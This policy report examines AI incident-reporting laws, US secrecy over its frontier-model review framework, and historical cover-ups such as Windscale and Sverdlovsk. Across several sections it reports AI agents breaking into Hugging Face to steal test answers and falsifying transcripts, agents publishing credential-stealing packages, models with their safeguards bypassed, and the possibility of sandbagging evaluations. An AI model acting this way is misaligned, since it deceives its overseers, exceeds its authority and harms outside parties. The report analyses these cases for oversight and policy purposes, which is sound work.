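| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Much the same developers | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | The state's emergency agency and attorney general; in the 24-hour cases, a suitable authority | Probably much as in California, plus audit summaries from 2028 |
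| EU, AI Act and code of practice (enforceable since August 2026) | Developers of models with systemic risk, generally those above 10^25 operations | A "serious incident" | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The AI Office | No general duty to publish |

The state laws depend heavily on how they define a critical safety incident. SB 53 has four categories:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
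- A catastrophic risk comes true. This means that a single incident contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, through weapons of mass destruction, crimes or cyberattacks that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model evading control.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show "materially increased catastrophic risk".

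New York and Illinois use the same definition. New York's act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts universities, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

A Californian incident report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the incident involved internal use. The Office of Emergency Services cannot demand a technical investigation or a second report. Signatories to the EU's stricter code must analyse the root cause, describe the chain of events, send updates at least every four weeks while the problem lasts, and file a final report within 60 days of solving it.

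California officials may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but not to other developers that might have the same weakness. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

Nobody routinely checks whether developers in California comply with SB 53. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will have to rely on the media, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois will require a yearly outside audit from 2028, but the auditors will check whether a developer followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe.

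### Would OpenAI have had to report the Hugging Face break-in?

Reporting the break-in was probably not mandatory in California. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, go through the state's definition of a reportable incident. The break-in caused no known injury and far less than $1 billion in damage, which rules out every category except deception.

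Deception has three required parts. The models must have deceived OpenAI. They got around its restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers, but when Arnold and Llerena wrote, soon after the event, the public could not tell whether the models had tried to hide this. LawAI has since reported that some of the AI agents falsified their transcripts, which makes this part easier to prove. The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to provoke it. It probably did, since OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skill in a closed environment, not whether they would attack a real company.

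The hardest part to prove is a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A company could argue that the models only stole some test answers, which is far less serious than 50 deaths. I think most outsiders would find that unpersuasive as a reason for silence, but it's a plausible reading of the law. It also isn't publicly known whether OpenAI used enough computing power to train the internal model for SB 53 to cover it.

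New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force in July. If they had been, the answer would probably have been the same, but with a shorter deadline.

The EU's rules come closer to requiring a report. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one involving death, serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property could plausibly fit, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects. But the European Commission's guidelines extend the definition to serious cybersecurity breaches. The code of practice, which OpenAI signed, sets a five-day deadline for reporting them, though neither document binds a court.

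The act also generally applies only to models on the EU market. The internal model was not on the market, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack, was released publicly on 9 July, two days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement was enough to bring the whole incident under the act, including what the internal model did. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much stronger case for saying nothing.

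OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. It did not report an earlier incident, in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages. Some of these tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI has also not said whether it told the office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. How much European officials know about such events therefore depends partly on how a company chooses to interpret an unclear law.

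A California executive order now directs state officials to recommend a new definition that would cover incidents like this one. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of testing models "it knew to be dangerous" without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major developer had found.

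### Whistleblowers and private briefings

Employees can tell a government what their employer has left out. California's SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage risk if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's work poses a "specific and substantial danger" of catastrophe. They may report this to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to act. California also protects any employee who reports a breach of the law to the authorities.

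SB 53 does not list journalists among the permitted recipients of disclosures, so it would not have protected Axios's sources for speaking to the press. METR points out that one Illinois provision names no permitted recipient, so it might cover disclosures to the press. The EU's AI Office has an online tool for whistleblowers, and EU law protects staff with European contracts against retaliation.

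Companies also brief politicians privately. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic held separate classified sessions for House Homeland Security Committee staff on their new models and the models' implications for cybersecurity, A News reported, citing Axios. One of the models was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was withholding from the general public. Committee members also saw a demonstration of models with their safeguards bypassed. August Pfluger, a congressman who attended, called it "very scary".

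These briefings are limited because the company decides what to include and how to describe it. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not of misaligned goals. According to Nathan Calvin, a critic whose complaints appear in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company later retreated from this explanation. Congress also has other sources, such as the written testimony that METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate on 30 September about the Hugging Face incident and similar problems across the industry.

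### Who can check what the companies say

Governments need their own testers to check any of this. Good figures for the staff and budget of America's CAISI are hard to find. Britain's institute is getting another £120 million. For comparison, METR alone raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August.

METR's access is also unusually deep. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and internal tools much like those of its own risk assessors (CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). They may publish without Anthropic's approval, apart from narrow redactions.

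Anthropic gave six METR researchers employee-level access and compared the arrangement to the way regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison is a little generous, because bank inspectors work for the state, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that all frontier developers host outside evaluators continuously and that the evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Governments would learn a lot from those reports, but still only second-hand.

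Developers also can't tell governments about problems they have missed. OpenAI's models first tried to escape around 9 July, but OpenAI found no evidence of it until 18 or 19 July, after Hugging Face had stopped the attack. In the autumn, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to catch misbehaving models, and found several new weaknesses.

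### What officials did know

Even so, senior officials had some knowledge of the most capable models. Before GPT-5.6 launched, the White House knew enough about it to ask OpenAI to limit its release. CAISI had tested unreleased models, congressional staff had attended classified briefings, and Britain's institute had warned the prime minister in writing. People at the companies were also making alarming statements in public. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment (the work of making models behave as intended) quoted Amodei's warning that development was becoming "too fast for us to keep safe".

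Officials could therefore know that stronger models existed and that many of the people building them were worried. They were much less likely to know how strong the models were, how often they misbehaved or how well anyone could control them. Covino and his co-authors suggested that Congress ask developers how many times in the past year an internal model had acted outside its limits, and how many of those cases any government body had heard about. State law was unlikely to compel answers to these basic questions.

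Ignorance is a good explanation of why no government has called a particular unreleased model dangerous. It doesn't explain well why Trump said he had no concern about extinction, because by then he could know that serious people disagreed without having access to any model. It also can't explain why the US government has not demanded more information, since the June order against Anthropic showed that officials could put enormous pressure on a developer within a day.

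## What do governments keep secret about AI, and on what grounds?

The US government keeps secret how it tests frontier models, most of what the tests find, the rules for reviewing models before release, and the names of the companies that get early access. Officials have good security grounds for hiding the tests but weaker grounds for hiding the rules. In one earlier case, the motive for withholding a report seems to have been political.

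### How American secrecy works

Classification legally marks government information as secret. The basic rules come from an executive order President Barack Obama signed in 2009. It sets three levels according to the harm a leak could reasonably be expected to cause: "Confidential" for damage to national security, "Secret" for serious damage and "Top Secret" for exceptionally grave damage. To read a classified document, a person needs clearance at the right level and a work-related need to see it.

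Only the president, the vice president, certain agency heads and officials with written authority may classify new information. They must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would cause, and the subject must be on a list that includes intelligence methods, weapons of mass destruction and science related to national security. They may not classify something to hide a crime or a mistake, to avoid embarrassment or to limit competition. Outsiders can seldom tell when an official breaks that rule, because they can't see the document.

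These rules cover only information that the government owns, produces or controls. If a developer's own tests show that its model can break into banks' computer systems, the developer can normally disclose this publicly.

US law makes an exception to its usual secrecy rules for nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, which dates from 1946, information about weapon design and the production of bomb fuel is secret from the moment it exists, whoever comes up with it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on whether the doctrine is constitutional. Congress has passed no such law for AI, so information about a model's ability to hack is not born secret, although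 a nuclear bomb design that a model wrote might be.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office can also order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defence agency thinks that publishing the patent application would harm national security. Each order lasts up to a year and can be renewed. Roughly 6,000 were in force in the early 2020s. This power probably matters little for frontier models, because developers mostly protect weights and training methods by keeping them secret rather than patenting them.

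The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) works in the other direction. Anyone may ask a federal agency for its records, and the agency must hand them over unless an exemption applies. Four of the nine exemptions matter for AI:

- Exemption 1 covers properly classified information.
- Exemption 3 covers information that another law protects from disclosure.
- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential business information.
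- Exemption 5 covers internal deliberation, legal advice and the president's communications with advisers.

Someone whose request fails can sue. The agency then usually has to produce a "Vaughn index", a list of the withheld documents with the exemption claimed for each. A judge can read the documents in private, but judges tend to defer to officials on national security.

### The red-teaming report

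The first known case of secrecy about AI testing predates the Trump administration. In autumn 2024, outside experts attacked several AI systems in a red-teaming exercise connected with NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, a summary of a WIRED investigation, reports that some systems disclosed personal data or gave guidance for cyberattacks. The testers also found parts of NIST's risk framework too vague to use.

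The government never published the testers' report, as one tester confirmed in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025). The tester added that it was January 2025 and that readers could draw their own conclusions. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials had held the report back to avoid a conflict with the incoming administration. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" even under President Joe Biden. The Commerce Department and NIST declined to comment.

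The claim about motive therefore relies on unnamed people, but it is plausible, and nobody seems to have given a security reason. In July 2025, Trump's own AI plan called for a similar exercise.

### What the June order makes secret

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created the voluntary review of frontier models. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the full text. Section 1 acknowledges that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". Section 2 covers defending computer systems, Section 4 covers prosecuting criminals who use AI, and Section 5 contains standard legal language. The word "classified" appears only once, in Section 3.

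| Part of the order | What it creates | Does the order make it secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 2(d) | A clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate the search for software flaws and their repair | No |
| Section 3(a) | Tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" | Yes |
| Section 3(a) | The threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" | Probably, since officials set it as part of the classified work |
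| Section 3(a) | The assessments of particular models | Partly; officials share them with developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| Section 3(b) | A voluntary framework giving the government up to 30 days with a model before its release to other "trusted partners" | No |
| Section 3(b) | The choice of trusted partners, who get a model early | No |

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's own, decides whether a model is covered. The order creates classified tests only for hacking, not for help with bioweapons or for loss of control, although CAISI's agreements with developers already allow testing in classified settings.

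The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order doesn't define "covered frontier model" and that the government's earlier testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency. CAISI had nevertheless published some of its work, including the assessments of Chinese models.

Within days of the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays anonymous sources from The Wall Street Journal. CAISI was to keep testing and sharing results within government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, so the pause may have had as much to do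 with rivalry between departments as with security.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials until 1 August to finish the framework. A White House official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that they met the deadline, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the framework with invited companies at the White House. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that only participating companies would see the details. The order did not require officials to publish them.

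Some of the details leaked the same day. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, the framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the 30 days, the developer must limit its employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log who uses it. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit versions close to release, which would leave out many of the unreleased models that the companies' own staff worry about most.

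Very little of the leaked material would help an attacker. The leak may have left out more sensitive passages, but governments normally publish definitions and security rules like these. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that it was unclear whether officials wanted secrecy for national security or did not want outside experts' opinions.

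Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, filed a FOIA request on 7 August for the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of those taking part, along with similar information about the clearinghouse, which the government had named GOLD EAGLE. The group sued on 1 September. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argued that the order classified only the testing method and that officials had already shown the framework to private companies.

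The White House seemed to accept part of this. A spokesperson said that officials wouldn't "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*.

In mid-September the White House science office produced 132 pages with nearly everything redacted. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found little in them beyond the names of two officials who had taken part in the discussions: Michael Kratsios, the office's director, and Ethan Klein, the chief technology officer. Protect Democracy then reached an agreement with the government on the documents and narrowed its request to four categories. But on 30 October the government declined to release the main documents, The Information reports in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

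It had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's letter and index. The records fall into three groups:

- The framework itself is seven pages long and dated 31 July. The government claimed that three exemptions protect it: 1, 3 and 5.
- A draft executive order on AI security from 24 May, also seven pages long, includes a discussion of legal authority. The government claimed Exemption 5.
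- The other 28 records are messages to AI companies naming the trusted partners cleared to receive a model early. The government claimed Exemptions 1, 3 and 4, on the ground that the names came from companies' confidential customer lists.

For Exemption 3, the government relied on a 2015 law that protects cyber-threat information that companies share with it. The draft order was the only record the government identified as covering the legal authority for the review. The index lists nothing on the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

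The claim that the framework is classified is odd given the spokesperson's remark. Under the 2009 rules, a senior official can classify a document after someone has requested it. That may have happened here, or the spokesperson may have spoken imprecisely. According to the letter, disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security, wording that matches neither the test for Secret nor the one for Top Secret.

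Exemption 5 also doesn't fit a finished policy well, because its protection for internal deliberation mostly covers drafts and advice. The government may have a stronger argument under the protection for presidential communications, which can extend to final documents. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims.

### CAISI and the White House

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, said in October that three senior officials at CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI, would report to Kratsios and Cairncross at the White House. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the unit. If so, Cairncross already had a role there when he helped to stop its reports.

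On 8 November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that a White House office had asked CAISSI officials to report to it informally. The report relied on two unnamed former government officials. The fuller text, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, describes a weak organisation with no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The government had hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months.

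By then the framework had been finished for three months, and CAISSI was still not publishing. Members of Congress had been asking why since August. CAISSI had paused publication while officials carried out the order, and the pause had lasted longer than the 60 days the order allowed for designing the review.

Critics told AP that the White House might alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the unit more influence and money. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice a change because CAISSI no longer publishes its findings.

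### The case for secrecy

For most products, publishing safety test results does little harm. The US government publishes car crash test results, and nobody can use them to make a weapon. A report on a frontier model could be much more useful to a criminal. If it shows that the model can break into a certain kind of industrial controller, and describes a way of prompting it that gets past its safeguards, an attacker can learn which model to use and how. The developer may need weeks to fix the flaw, and if the model is open, people who have downloaded it can keep using the flawed version indefinitely.

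Tests of a model's hacking ability could also expose the state's own methods. The NSA breaks into foreign networks. To judge how dangerous a model is, NSA experts might compare what it can do with techniques that only they know, or check whether it can find software flaws that nobody else has noticed. Publishing the test would reveal those techniques and flaws. The score alone could show a rival government which unreleased model was most worth stealing.

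The list of trusted partners is sensitive for a similar reason. Each partner has access to a model that the developer considers too dangerous for general release, and some partners' networks will be easier to break into than the developer's. Officials reportedly suspected in June that a group linked to China had already obtained Mythos. The list is also commercially sensitive because it is, in effect, part of the developer's customer list.

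Secrecy also helps keep developers cooperating. No federal law obliges them to hand over their models, and a developer that expected competitors to read about its model's design and weaknesses might stop volunteering it, leaving the government knowing less. It also protects the tests. Developers who know the questions can train a model on the answers, or train it to perform just badly enough to escape review, so the score is then a poor measure of the model.

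These arguments are strong, and many of the critics accept them in part. In *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) agrees that officials should withhold anything that could help someone carry out an AI-powered cyberattack.

### The case against

Londoño complains that the government has hidden the whole testing process when it could have hidden only the dangerous parts. Government tests are meant to give people a second opinion on a developer's claims. If outsiders don't know what the testers looked for or whether they were good at finding it, they have to trust the government as well as the developer.

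The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the more technical objection that the NSA's director has a leading role in setting the standard and also decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. The worst errors could be simple ones, such as a test that misses one method of attack and so passes a dangerous model. The experts who might have spotted the gap would never see the test.

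Keeping test results secret can also mislead customers. In September Altman said OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive". But neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A customer who heard Altman's remark could reasonably think that officials had found Astra safe, though the remark established only that they had looked at it.

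Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to rule out. Early access to a powerful model is worth a lot of money, and companies outside the process can't find out why another company got it. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argues on behalf of Protect Democracy that the administration has pitted companies against one another and retaliated against AI developers, so people should not simply trust it to act fairly. This doesn't prove that the administration has chosen partners corruptly, but if it has chosen them fairly, publishing its criteria would help it show that.

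The rules are also hard to follow for companies that have not seen them. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered. The technology news site TNW reported that in September, signatories with little else in common urged the White House to publish the framework's terms, arguing that the government has a basic responsibility to share how it reviews models.

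Secrecy leaves the public without warning. Suppose testers found that a new model could shut down hospital networks. Trusted partners might hear of it and prepare, while a small hospital outside the group would not. The order does direct officials to give rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities access to better security tools, and the clearinghouse is meant to get software fixes to those who need them. A hospital could therefore receive the right fix without learning why it was urgent. But hospitals often put off installing fixes, and are more likely to do so when they don't know about the danger.

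On balance, the arguments for secrecy justify withholding the tests, the detailed results and perhaps the partners' names, but not the length of a review, the legal authority for it, or what happens when a developer and the government disagree. The need for secrecy also doesn't explain why officials avoid general warnings. Anthropic has told the public how good Mythos 5 is at hacking, and Britain's prime minister warned of a "tipping point" without disclosing any test questions. American officials could do the same without declassifying anything.

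### Public thresholds and secret tests

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, proposes a compromise in which the government would publish the threshold at which a model needs review but keep secret the tests it then runs. She takes the idea from export controls, which have long set public limits for encryption and computing hardware while keeping officials' assessment methods classified.

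Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in a key doubles the work of trying every possible value, so trying every 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as much work as trying every 40-bit key. For much of the 1990s, American companies could export mass-market software with 40-bit keys fairly easily, but usually needed special permission for anything much stronger. A company could tell from its own design whether its software was within the limit, and the NSA never had to disclose how quickly it could break a key.

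The precedent supports De Mooy in that respect, but it is less encouraging in another, because the limits went out of date and officials were slow to update them. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit key in eight days with spare computing power. Three years later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in less than three days. The government relaxed most of the controls in 2000. The weak encryption designed to satisfy the controls stayed in some software for years, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still make some websites use it.

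AI also has no exact equivalent of key length, which a programmer chooses. A developer learns how well a model can hack only by training and testing it. The nearest substitute is the amount of computation used in training, which a developer can estimate beforehand. De Mooy describes the weaknesses of this measure: a developer can arrange its work to stay just below the limit, better methods get more ability from the same computation, and cheap extra training can change what a finished model can do.

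She therefore wants the limit to be only a first screen. Models above it would go on to the secret tests, and officials would check for later changes and keep updating the criteria. Officials would publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, such as finding and exploiting software flaws without human help, but not the test questions.

The compromise looks workable for the threshold. California and the EU already publish computing limits, so a foreign government would learn almost nothing new from a federal limit of the same kind. Developers would at least know in advance whether to expect a review. The limit might miss a small but dangerous model, which is a good reason to let officials also review models below it.

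A public threshold still wouldn't show whether the secret tests were any good. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. They could check the NSA's work without publishing it, and the government would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners.

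De Mooy would add yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took and what officials decided, along with prompt public notice of any restriction. The yearly figures carry little risk, but a notice that names an unreleased model as too dangerous could attract thieves. Officials could reduce that risk by delaying the notice until the developer has secured the model.

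### Hidden results and hidden accidents

It is well documented that the US government withholds test results and the rules of its review. Some people also suspect it of hiding AI accidents, but there is much less evidence for that.

The lawsuit has not produced any incident reports. The index lists a policy, a draft order and messages about customers. Protect Democracy never asked for incident reports, so the index wouldn't list any even if the government had them. The red-teaming report is the closest known case, but it described weaknesses that testers had deliberately looked for.

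The best-known incidents of 2026 became public without a government announcement because OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed their own models' break-ins. If the US government wanted to keep these incidents secret, it did not succeed. It may also have few accident reports to withhold, since federal law does not require developers to file them.

Governments elsewhere hold reports that the public hasn't seen, such as those that developers have sent to the EU's AI Office. This confidentiality is ordinary and encourages companies to report. Some of these reports may well describe events that outsiders haven't heard of, but no leak or court case has yet shown that a government used confidentiality rules to cover up a serious one.

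If a government is hiding an AI accident, the accident most likely happened in its military or intelligence agencies. Three days after signing the June order, Trump told officials in a separate memorandum to make the most advanced frontier models widely available to national security staff. Under the ordinary classification rules, officials could lawfully keep an accident on these agencies' networks secret for 25 years or more if disclosure would harm national security. They could not lawfully do so just to hide a mistake, but outsiders would have great difficulty telling which reason applied.

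## Have secrecy and censorship hidden technological accidents before?

Governments have hidden serious accidents before, in one case for almost 32 years. Five well-documented cases help explain when concealment works, what ends it and what harm it does. Two of them happened within two weeks of each other in 1957.

### Windscale, 1957

Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, had two reactors that made plutonium for Britain's first atomic bomb. Radiation stored energy in their graphite cores, and operators had to heat the graphite from time to time to release it. On 8 October 1957 they heated it a second time, too soon and too fast, and the uranium fuel caught fire. They put the fire out with water on 11 October.

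The main danger was iodine-131, which settles on grass, passes into milk and collects in children's thyroid glands, where it can cause cancer. *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I* (McNally, Wakeford and colleagues, 2024) describes how officials banned the sale of local milk for about six weeks and had roughly three million litres poured down drains. The public therefore knew about the accident.

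Prime Minister Harold Macmillan hid the explanation for the fire. A committee under the physicist Sir William Penney interviewed 37 people and reported within 16 days of the fire, strongly criticising the plant's technical and organisational failings. When MPs pressed for publication on 29 October, Macmillan said one of his aims was to protect the "tremendous, unique reputation of our scientists", according to Hansard (1957), the record of parliamentary debates. On 8 November he promised the "fullest possible information" (Hansard) but published only a less technical version. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the Atomic Energy Authority, which ran the plant, had wanted to publish the whole report. The Los Angeles Times' *British Nuclear Accident Cover-up Stirs Controversy* reports that officials instead set about recalling the copies in circulation, while giving information from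 the inquiry to an American atomic energy team.

Macmillan thought the failings described in the report could jeopardize his negotiations with the United States to resume nuclear cooperation, as the radiation scientist Richard Wakeford explains in Davies (2017), *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents*. Cooperation resumed the next year. The report stayed secret until 1988, when the government released it under its 30-year rule for old papers.

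A minister said then that the latest papers held nothing new on the fire's causes or effects (Hansard (1988)). This was largely fair, because the 1957 version had summarised the technical findings accurately. But Macmillan's introduction had blamed unnamed operators for "faults of judgement". The historian Lorna Arnold, who later studied all the papers, thought the accident had become inevitable and that the operators had shown great courage.

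The secrecy probably caused few deaths, if any, because the milk ban didn't depend on publishing the report. McNally and colleagues found five thyroid cancers among 4,709 people born in the more contaminated areas between 1950 and 1958. Their rate was about a third lower than in the rest of the county, though with so few cases the true rate could easily be somewhat higher than elsewhere. In *The unacceptable toll of Britain's nuclear disaster*, Ahlstrom gives a total of up to 240 cancer deaths from the accident, but this is a calculated figure that he concedes nobody could confirm.

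### Kyshtym, 1957

On 29 September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a Soviet plutonium complex in the southern Urals. The accident is named after the nearby town of Kyshtym because Soviet maps did not show the closed city where the plant's workers lived. The authorities moved about 10,700 people out of 23 rural communities, according to Norway's radiation authority (DSA 2007). The accident now rates a 6 on the international nuclear scale, one level below Chernobyl.

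The plant made material for bombs, so nearly everything about it was already secret. The Soviet government first admitted the explosion in June 1989, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident* reported.

The CIA had known for most of that time. According to *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957 and the Politics of the Cold War* (Rabl, 2012), the agency had reports of a nuclear accident dating back to May 1958, and by 1960 informants and aerial photographs had given it a clear picture. Rabl argues that American officials kept quiet to protect the image of their own young nuclear industry and to avoid questions about Hanford, the American plutonium site. An undated CIA memo confirms the silence, recommending against the release of an unclassified account even though one might have corrected "greatly exaggerated" stories in the press. The memo does not confirm Rabl's explanation,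 and the agency may also have wanted to protect its sources.

Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, mentioned the explosion in *Two decades of dissidence* (Medvedev, 1976), an article for *New Scientist*. Western nuclear experts doubted him. He then worked out the rough location and scale of the contamination from Soviet papers on radioactive lakes and wildlife, even though the papers omitted where the research was done. CIA files became public in 1977, but some American government scientists still weren't convinced. In *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster*, a 1982 report from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, Soran and Stillman thought "a series of relatively minor incidents, embellished by rumor" more likely. Soviet records later showed that Medvedev had been much closer to the truth, as *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019) explains.

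The death toll is still uncertain. One CIA file quoted Soviet sources who said that hundreds had died. Buldakov, Demin and colleagues, in *Medical Consequences of the Radiation Accident in the Southern Urals in 1957*, found no unusual rates of illness even among the 1,150 people with the highest doses, but they worked for the government that had hidden the accident. The evacuation took 22 months, and some families lived on contaminated land throughout. For three decades, engineers elsewhere who stored similar waste in tanks could not study what had gone wrong.

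### Sverdlovsk, 1979

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Inhaled anthrax usually kills within days unless doctors give the right antibiotics early. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) lists 66 deaths. The Soviet account gave 64, and a Russian list drawn up to compensate families has 68 names. Later tests on preserved tissue did not support anthrax in three of those 68 cases.

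Soviet officials said people had eaten contaminated meat. The Soviet Union had joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, so admitting the real source would have exposed it to accusations of breaking the treaty. The KGB confiscated the hospital records. News of the outbreak reached the Western press by early 1980, and American officials blamed the military site. But when Soviet doctors presented the meat story in the United States in 1988, Meselson and the colleagues who met them thought it plausible, though they wanted more evidence.

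Russian newspapers began to question the story in 1990. In May 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, was quoted as saying that the KGB had admitted a military cause. Meselson's team arrived the next month. They did not have the hospital records, so they used the compensation list, gravestones, pathologists' notes and interviews with relatives to map where 66 patients had probably spent their days. Fifty-seven had been in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, running south from Compound 19. Livestock had died in villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

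The team dated the leak to 2 April. Five of the victims lived and worked outside the strip but had attended army reserve classes inside it, starting that day. Airport records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of the day and hardly ever did so again that month. The leak may have involved less than a gram of spores.

More people probably died because of the secrecy. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* reports that the military didn't tell even the local health authorities what they were dealing with. Doctors confirmed anthrax on 11 April, and Meselson's case list shows that at least 21 people had died by the end of that day. Victims most often fell ill nine or ten days after breathing in the spores, so a warning on 2 April would have given doctors time to treat many of them. Even after 11 April, health teams gave antibiotics to patients' households and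 burned uninspected meat at checkpoints. With a warning, they could have looked for everyone who had been downwind.

### Chernobyl, 1986

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in the early hours of 26 April 1986. Soviet authorities did not evacuate the workers' town next to the plant until about 36 hours later. On 28 April, staff at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away, detected abnormal radiation. Sweden pressed Moscow for an explanation, and that evening Soviet television broadcast a short statement. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, did not address the country about the accident until 14 May.

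Some of the concealment lasted longer. The Soviet Union gave foreign experts a detailed account in August but mostly blamed the operators. The Politburo, the country's top leadership, had known since July that the reactor's design was at fault, according to an introduction to declassified papers that mashupmaster reprints in *Hidden Cold War History*. In a revised 1992 report, the IAEA put much more of the blame on the design.

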